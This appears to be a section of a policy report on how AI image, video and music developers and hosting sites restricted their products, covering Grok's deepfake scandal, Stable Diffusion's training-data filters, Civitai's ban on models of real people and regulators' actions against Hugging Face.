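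The filters also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent, possibly because the original pictures more often showed women in sexual contexts. An earlier OpenAI model trained on filtered data drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo". OpenAI then gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training, which reduced both drops to about 1%.

The finished product also refused prompts and uploaded pictures that its filters flagged, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*. It warned users that they could lose their accounts for repeated attempts, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Outside researchers who tested the model that February had advised OpenAI to start with only trusted users. About 400 people had access at first, according to an article republished by the AI Incident Database. By May 18 OpenAI was ready to admit up to 1,000 more a week (OpenAI's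 *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022)).

The timing rules out most deepfake laws as a cause. OpenAI said it filtered the training data to keep generated images from violating its content policy. It didn't cite legal risk for sexual images, although it did raise legal questions about the model's tendency to reproduce some training pictures, which could infringe copyright or expose private photographs.

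Older laws may still have mattered, because a generator that made child abuse images would have created illegal material on OpenAI's own servers, whatever the law said about deepfakes of adults. Embarrassment was another risk, and Futurism remarked at the launch that there was "plenty of precedent for AI projects going awry". According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI kept filtering explicit training data for the next version and also removed public figures' names from users' prompts.

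### Grok before and after January 14

xAI released a much more permissive product under stricter laws. Grok's new image-editing feature appeared on X in late December 2025, seven months after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, and users soon found that it would undress people in photographs.

Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok produced differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million in 11 days, or about 11,000 an hour on average, according to Particle.news' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an estimated peak of only 6,700 an hour. Because this peak is lower than the other estimate's average, the two probably use different definitions. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images. Over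 half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of the people appeared to be minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

Officials acted within days of each other. The dates in the table come from Kapoor, the regulators and RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom gives X until January 9 to explain itself |
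| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California announces an investigation, and X announces its restrictions |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

X first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which it said would keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. That made offenders easier to identify, but it left the feature in place and gave people a reason to subscribe. The January 14 restrictions went further. X imposed them nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, when it had already lost access to two countries and faced possible UK fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

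That pressure explains the timing, but conduct laws determined where one of the restrictions applied. X blocked bikini and underwear pictures only where they were illegal, so it must have compared the laws of different countries. In England, for example, an image of someone covered only by underwear can count as intimate.

Google was subject to many of the same laws, but Daffalla and colleagues note that its Gemini models already had explicit policies and technical safeguards against sexual content. Companies evidently had a wide choice of designs under the law until regulators focused on a particular one.

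### Whether the restrictions held

X said its geographic block covered the Grok account and "Grok in X", but did not mention Grok's separate website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation in June 2026 found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. The images could have been made before January, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of poor filtering, but the guides are a sign that the filtering had gaps too.

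British law has a similar gap. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom concluded on February 3 that it could investigate X but had no jurisdiction in this case over xAI, which built the model. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about stand-alone chatbots. X's announcement, like Ofcom's powers, focused on the social network. Theory would predict this of a company doing the minimum to satisfy a regulator, although X may simply have dealt first with the place where the scandal started.

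Ofcom welcomed the January restrictions but kept its case open. In February and March its researchers planned to test X and Grok using their own accounts. On October 14 it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet issued a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

The same update describes a smaller change with an unusually clear cause. Ofcom had found that some accounts could view pornography on X without proving their age, under specific conditions unrelated to the reports about Grok. X changed the system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case. Companies seem to make quicker and more precise corrections when a regulator identifies a particular fault than when they respond to a statute alone.

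The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large services. The Commission saw no need for emergency measures in January because X kept adjusting its filters, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. The threat of a penalty was credible because the Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency and other matters (SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*).

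Vergnolle (2026) reviewed X's compliance on December 3 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, when the Commission had still not decided the Grok case. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X already had a legal duty to examine its design for this kind of risk, but the duty had little visible effect until the images caused a scandal.

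California's attorney general followed the January announcement with a letter ordering xAI to stop producing the images. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that the two states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". If the states prove these claims, they will have shown that the company chose weak safeguards for business reasons despite the law.

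The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and that offenders had worked hard to get around them. In July xAI sued a user it accused of making child abuse images with Grok. Suing users costs far less than redesigning a model and supports the company's argument that users are responsible. However, SpaceX had put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Clubic. That figure came after the January restrictions, so it can't explain why X adopted them, but it gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep them.

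### Face-swap apps

Grok attracted attention because it was famous and its images appeared in public. Daffalla and colleagues studied less conspicuous apps that put one person's face on another's body. They found 420 in Apple's and Google's app stores and tested the 155 that let users supply pictures of both the face and the body. In each app, they tried to put the faces of four clothed people on nude bodies. All the pictures were AI-generated, and the four pairs included men and women with light and dark skin.

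| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Allowed some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

Sharing such pictures without consent was already a crime in many countries, yet most developers had not added a basic nudity filter. None of the apps advertised nudification, and most did not specifically prohibit it in their terms of service. This fits the prediction that penalties for users have little effect on design when the maker faces no consequences. Daffalla and colleagues published these findings in May 2026, before England's law on tools and the EU's ban on inadequately protected systems took effect. Repeating the test now would show whether those laws have made a difference.

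Store rules may explain part of the gap between Apple's and Google's app stores. Google required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific policy on it. The comparison is useful because developers on both stores face much the same laws. But the stores also carry different apps, and Reface, which appeared on both, failed on the same picture in each version. A better test would follow the same apps before and after a store changed its rules.

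Of the 16 apps that refused only some swaps, eight had filters that failed only on people with dark skin. A regulator that tested safeguards on only one kind of face might approve a filter that leaves many people unprotected.

Fifty other apps were not tested because they let users upload only a face and supplied the body from a set of templates. None of the templates was nude, though 22 of the apps offered suggestive ones, such as bikini pictures. This design prevents users from choosing a nude body, and the app doesn't have to detect nudity. The developers may have chosen it because it is simple, but it shows that a safeguard doesn't have to be an elaborate filter.

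Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores*, the unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads on Google Play alone. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from US developers, and 23 came from developers in India or China. Apple and Google are therefore much easier for American officials to influence than the developers.

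But the stores do not always hide such tools. For *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's app store for "nudify". The top result was an advertisement for Collart, an app that could digitally undress women, and the first unpaid result was Grok.

Many websites do not depend on an app store. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online. Pages about another 22 members combined their biography or portrait with a link to an AI generation tool. Most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites, which stronger safeguards at Google or X do not affect. The EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest services.

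### Marks on generated images

The duty to mark AI output provides a clearer test of the law because researchers measured marking before the duty applied. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made pictures with 50 popular image generators and checked the results for marks. They used an ordinary prompt and one that openly asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's.

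Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) added a machine-readable mark to at least some pictures. Only four always added a visible label, and another five did so in the free version or if the user chose it. Five of the nine systems with visible labels let users remove them by ticking a box or by paying. A law that made visible labels compulsory would prevent companies from charging users to remove them.

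Eight of the ten companies that had trained their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Apps built on somebody else's model often lacked a mark even when the original developer used one. xAI was among the eight, but marking a picture is a separate decision from refusing to make it.

The largest developers adopted marks well before the EU required them. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest several commercial reasons. For example, models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated pictures, so a company benefits if it can recognize its own output. The law had also already been enacted, and some companies may have been preparing for it.

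Companies had similarly mixed motives for watermarking text. Google began watermarking its models' text in 2024, two years before the EU duty began, while OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided not to use it, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Anthropic deployed one in 2026, the year the duty began. Anthropic's timing is consistent with the law having an effect, but Google's shows that a company might watermark text without the duty.

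About 190 signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to provide ways of detecting their output, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The AI Act does not require independent checks that the marks work. Without an audit like the one in 2025, a company could formally comply by using a mark that disappears when a user posts the picture. Twelve of the systems in that audit used metadata, which is easy to strip and which social networks often remove automatically.

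### Music generators

AI music services changed their products after lawsuits from the same industry that had pursued YouTube. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written prompts. The record companies' main claim was that the services had copied their recordings to train the models. This claim concerns the services' own conduct, so the *Cox* ruling on liability for what users do does not resolve it.

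Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two companies announced a licensed service for 2026. In the meantime, Udio would keep users' songs inside a "walled garden", with fingerprinting and filtering. Udio turned off downloads immediately, then allowed them again for 48 hours after customers complained that they could no longer get the songs they had made.

Warner settled with both services that November. Under its agreement with Suno, free users of the planned licensed models could play and share songs but not download them. Paying users would have a monthly download limit and could buy more downloads. Universal and Sony did not join the Suno settlement.

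These events are good evidence that the settlements led Udio and Suno to restrict downloads. The two companies faced almost identical lawsuits, but the lawsuits alone had not ended downloads at either one. Udio turned downloads off when it settled with Universal. Suno still offered them in the weeks that followed, then agreed to limit them when it settled with Warner.

This partly repeats the history of Content ID. Copyright liability led the parties to negotiate, licensing determined what they built, and fingerprinting let them enforce the agreement. But Content ID lets a video circulate and sends the revenue to the copyright owner. Udio keeps songs from leaving the service, perhaps because a generated song can compete with a record company's recordings, whereas a home video with a song in the background seldom does. Udio's users lost more in the settlement than YouTube's users did with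 Content ID, and they had no part in negotiating the terms.

### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube's likeness detection resembles Content ID much more closely. YouTube announced in 2024 that it was developing the system, and in October 2025 it opened the system to creators in its partner program, who share its advertising revenue. A creator supplies government identification and a short video of their face. The software looks for that face in other people's uploads, and the creator can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove a video.

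As with Content ID, a match alone doesn't establish that a video should be removed. YouTube warned creators that the results might include genuine clips of them, and it considers factors such as parody before removing a video. Creators have to request removal, whereas copyright owners can usually block or claim a matching video automatically. There is also less money to share, because most people who find a deepfake of themselves want it removed, while Content ID paid for itself partly by turning infringing videos into licensed ones.

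No federal law required YouTube to search for faces. The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images and depends on complaints. The NO FAKES bill would go further, and YouTube publicly supported it in April 2025, six months before the wider launch. YouTube may have been preparing for a law, trying to shape it, or protecting the creators who earn it money. These motives are hard to separate because each could have led to the same product. YouTube's decision to limit the tool to partners at first best fits the last motive, since a deepfake law would also protect people who have never made a video.

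### A release restricted for other reasons

AI companies also restrict products over misuse that has little to do with deepfakes or copyright. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. It gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the ability to exploit flaws had improved sharply, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

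Laws have banned hacking for decades, but Anthropic gave the model's abilities as its reason for limiting who could use it. The harm could have been serious even if no court ever held a developer responsible. OpenAI made a similar decision in 2022, when it gave DALL-E 2 to a few hundred people before opening it to everyone else. Both companies limited access while they learned what people might do with their models.

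On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare described the government's new powers over releases as a licensing system in practice.

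Export controls restrict what a company may supply and to whom, so the government could act before anyone misused the models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all its customers, whereas in January X could choose which pictures to block, in which countries and on which of its services.

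## What happened with openly released models

xAI could restrict Grok within days, and Anthropic could withdraw two models from every customer, because both companies ran their models on computers they controlled. Stability AI did not have that option with Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights it released in August 2022, four months after OpenAI gave its first users access to DALL-E 2.

### Why a developer can't undo a release

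Mai and colleagues explain that once people have downloaded a model, its developer has to rely on indirect signs of how they use it, such as download counts and the example images that users post. People can falsify much of this information, and it disappears when they share the model privately. A developer can ask for contact details before a download, but that only records who has a copy.

Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion with a license, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that none of these was a substantial barrier to misuse. The company could not enforce its terms against people running the model at home, and the filter was separate from the model, so users could turn it off. Researchers also got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, a closed model, but Kamachee and colleagues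 know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people. Louk (2026) notes in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* that an open model cannot be "shut off" unless its creator has built in a kill switch.

People remove safeguards from other kinds of open model too. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety measures, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks.

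A safeguard in the training data is harder to remove, because users have to teach the model something it never learned. Stability AI trained the first versions on lightly filtered images from LAION-5B, a huge public dataset drawn from the web. In December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained CSAM. The organization behind the dataset had a strong legal reason to act, and it withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

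Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. About a year after Thiel's report, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025).

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI did filter the training data for the second generation, Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It trained the model on a part of LAION-5B from which it had removed adult content. A third generation, SDXL, followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues measured how much explicit material there was for each generation on Civitai, a site for sharing models and pictures. They ran the same three searches for each generation and counted the adapted models with an explicit tag.

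| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content filtered from training data | Very little | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Search hits for explicit content | At least 179,345 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Adapted models tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit models for every 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |

The totals for 1.x and probably SDXL are too low, because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results for a search. One picture can also appear in several searches, and an explicit picture doesn't necessarily show a real person. None of this could explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

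The main complication is that few people used 2.x for anything. The last two rows imply that Civitai had about 76,000 non-explicit models based on 1.x but only about 900 based on 2.x. The filtered 2.x generation had about 200 times fewer explicit models than 1.x, but it also had about 80 times fewer non-explicit ones. The lower share of explicit models accounts for only a factor of about 2.5, and the general unpopularity of 2.x accounts for the rest.

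The filter may have made 2.x unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" it because it couldn't generate explicit content. Others complained that it depicted celebrities and imitated artists poorly. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture and the community's preferences may also have contributed. Dissatisfied users could keep using 1.x, which Stability AI could not take back. The comparison is good evidence that filtering changes which model people choose, but not that it reduces the number of explicit images they make.

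Stability AI appears to have dropped the filter after these complaints. Its technical report on SDXL doesn't describe how the company handled explicit training data, so Kamachee and colleagues infer the reversal from how people used the model. The inference is plausible because, although users could have added the missing ability to SDXL by fine-tuning it, they could have done the same with 2.x, and few did.

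If it is correct, the filter lasted eight months. No law required it. Unlike YouTube's Content ID, it earned nothing and drove users away, and no regulator or business partner is known to have insisted on it.

Stability AI later changed its acceptable use policy to prohibit people from generating sexually explicit content with its models, effective July 31, 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would stop offering the company's core models in its image generator. A business with a public website had a reason to comply, but Stability AI could do little to enforce the new terms on copies people had on their own computers.

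### Adapters and resistance to retraining

Filtering the original training data also does little to limit what users add later. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 94% of the items on Civitai were adapters, whose creators seldom disclose their training pictures. One of the 30 most popular, with 363,060 downloads, referred to nudification in its name. The share of pictures posted by users on the site that Civitai rated as not suitable for all ages rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

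Researchers are trying to make models resist this kind of retraining. In a technique called unlearning, a developer trains a finished model to lose a particular ability. In most cases, users can partly restore the ability with a little fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues describe a more resistant method that Abdalla and colleagues published in 2025. Image models trained with this method withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the model's parameters) on explicit pictures and could still learn from harmless ones.

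Hawkins and colleagues report that training an ordinary adapter can take as little as 15 minutes, so a model that resists retraining is a real obstacle for a hobbyist. But once one person overcomes that resistance and shares the result, nobody else needs to repeat the work. Resistance to retraining is therefore much more useful when the sites that distribute models remove the versions that have overcome it.

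### What video developers disclosed

Video models have since reached the stage that image models reached in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten families of open-weight video models had published about preventing sexual misuse. Each family had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025.

| Measure | Developers who reported it publicly |
|---|---|
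| Filtering explicit training data | 1 of 10 |
| Training the finished model to resist misuse | 0 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual content | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Prohibiting intimate images without consent in the license | 5 of 10 |

The most common measure was a license term, which is the easiest to adopt and the hardest to enforce. None of the developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore or add the ability to generate sexual content, although much of the misuse involves adapted versions. The researchers asked all ten developers for more information, and only the developers of CogVideoX replied. They said briefly that they had filtered explicit data and tested for explicit content, but did not explain how.

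A developer may have safeguards that it doesn't describe, and the researchers read only reports in English. However, a general statement about filtering is not much better evidence of effective safeguards than no statement. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering explicit data for its Wan models, yet they dominate explicit AI video. On three Reddit forums for such material, they accounted for 40% of the search hits for the ten model families, compared with 16% on three general forums. On Civitai, they accounted for 94% of the explicit videos but also 91% of the others, so their lead there mostly reflects their overall popularity.

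Developers have little reason to say more, because publishing details invites criticism that silent competitors avoid. Some newer laws could change this. Arkansas's Act 827, enacted in April 2025, lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer did not have "reasonable safeguards". Under such a law, a developer needs some evidence of what it did before release.

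### Civitai bans models of real people

Websites that distribute models are easier to pressure than the models' users. By December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 models with a celebrity tag on Civitai, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 generated likenesses of women. Some of the models generated likenesses of little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site but allowed models that could make them elsewhere.

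Some of Civitai's features encouraged this work. It had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Users could also offer payment for particular content. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that comparable sites lacked this feature. But the creators of the celebrity models received only about $1,500 in total from tips in the site's virtual currency, so losing that income would not have deterred many of them.

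Civitai depended on card payments. In May 2025 its payment processor withdrew because it did not want to support platforms that allowed explicit AI content, and after May 23 users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships, LA Weekly reported. Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, said the company would look for a processor that specialized in high-risk businesses rather than remove explicit content.

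The new payment partners also set conditions. On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced a ban on all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. The company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change within the week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which had become law that week, and said "we have to comply".

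Neither law required Civitai's ban. The Take It Down Act's removal duty was still a year away, and the EU had not yet banned nudification systems. Pressure from payment companies better explains the ban and its timing, although the new laws may have made those companies more cautious. As with Mastercard's rules for adult websites, the private requirement went well beyond the statutes and also covered lawful satire, such as a model for making fun of Vladimir Putin.

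Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had begun saving copies before the ban, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of the models, about a tenth of the number deleted, to Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose. The proportion that survived must be higher, because people were still uploading models at the time and nobody can count private copies. But casual users could no longer find these models by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name.

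Other sites were becoming stricter at the same time. Tensor.Art, a similar service, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The research on closing piracy websites suggests that restrictions on several sites at once have more effect than a ban on one, but no one has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after these changes.

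Civitai's policy eventually helped its business. The company later said it had regained ordinary card payments through Stripe for a service called Civitai Green, and that its moderation had become "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center". The prospect of regaining card payments gave Civitai a continuing reason to enforce its rules. Stability AI had no such reason when users complained about its filter.

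### What Australia obtained from Hugging Face

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the models from Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues cite reports that some of the models stayed online for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual content created without consent, but a model of a real person produces such content only when someone prompts it to. Hawkins and colleagues thought these models probably violated a broader rule about consent, while 404 Media found no rule that explicitly prohibited them.

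Australia's online safety regulator had more success on a narrower issue. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns about compliance with Australian law. The new terms required all account holders to take steps to minimize the risk that people would use their uploaded models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

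The new terms bind Hugging Face as well as its users. If the company learns of a violation, from a report or its own checks, it has to enforce the terms. If it doesn't, eSafety can take action and seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The terms apply to all account holders, so Australian law affected uploaders in other countries too. However, eSafety's announcement did not mention sexual images of adults, and the company did not promise to examine models before publication. This is close to what theory predicts for a duty that begins only when a company knows of a violation.

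An audit eight months later suggests that the new terms required little. Hugging Face offers Spaces, free demonstrations that let people run a model in a web browser without downloading it. Because Spaces are hosted, somebody can filter requests even when the model's weights are open. AI Forensics reviewed almost 500 of them. According to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee to Hugging Face's chief executive (2026), only 3% showed evidence of checking the output, and none checked users' prompts or pictures.

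AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of requests were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The report's summary puts requests involving children at 6.7%, while a technical note puts them at up to 4.5%, possibly because the two figures were calculated from different totals. The sample covers only people who found these image editors, so it is weak evidence about Hugging Face's users in general.

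Bouchaud and Faddoul's technical note *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* proposes that a platform could test such demonstrations automatically. The test would have to establish both that the finished picture contained nudity and that the person in it was still recognizably the person in the original. Nudity alone would not be enough, since adults may create explicit pictures with consent.

Within days of the audit, France's high commissioner for children referred its findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission said it was examining them and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to MLex. The AI Act may cover an unfiltered Space more clearly than a file of weights, because a Space is a finished system that people can use without modifying anything.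 Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could also increase the pressure on the site, because it would then have an owner with far more to lose.

### Obstacles for users or defenses downstream

These cases are relevant to a dispute about where to put safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should filter training data and make models harder to retrain, even if some people get around these measures. They reject the argument that one company's precautions are pointless once a less careful one releases a similar model. Many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up when a tool is hard to find or use. Kamachee and colleagues also cite research on piracy in which legal sales rose by 11–14% after search engines removed links to pirated copies. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* (2026) similarly calls for "adding friction",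 pointing to cases in schools.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), that most defenses belong downstream of the model, where more of the context is available, such as in the recipient's email filter. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The same reasoning applies to intimate images, because a model that can depict a consenting adult can usually depict someone who has not consented, and filtering the training data removes both uses.

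The Stable Diffusion figures give each side some support. People made very little explicit material with the filtered generation of models, although anyone could have retrained them, so an obstacle that experts could overcome still mattered in practice. But ordinary uses almost disappeared too, as critics of model-level safeguards would expect if the filter was responsible. Users also had an unfiltered alternative that worked just as well for their purposes. The piracy comparison is weaker here because a frustrated pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate has no lawful substitute and must give up or find another tool.

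Spam has to pass through a mail provider, but a deepfake that someone makes and keeps at home never passes through a service that could block it. When images do spread, a host can act on information about consent that no model has, but usually only after some harm has been done. The audit of Hugging Face shows that a company well placed to intervene may not do so without pressure.

The strongest evidence concerns the sites between developers and users, where both sides can accept safeguards. Civitai removed tens of thousands of models without changing any base model, and only about a tenth are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face. After a warning from eSafety, a company withdrew three nudification services in Australia that had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety says the services later returned in modified form under a new owner, so regulators have to keep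 watching even after a provider complies.

Developers' filtering probably matters most when a model is clearly better than anything people can already download, because people who stay with an older model then get worse results. Stability AI missed that opportunity by filtering only its second release, not its first. For video, Alibaba's Wan models may already be good enough that many users would ignore a safer competitor unless it produced much more convincing results.
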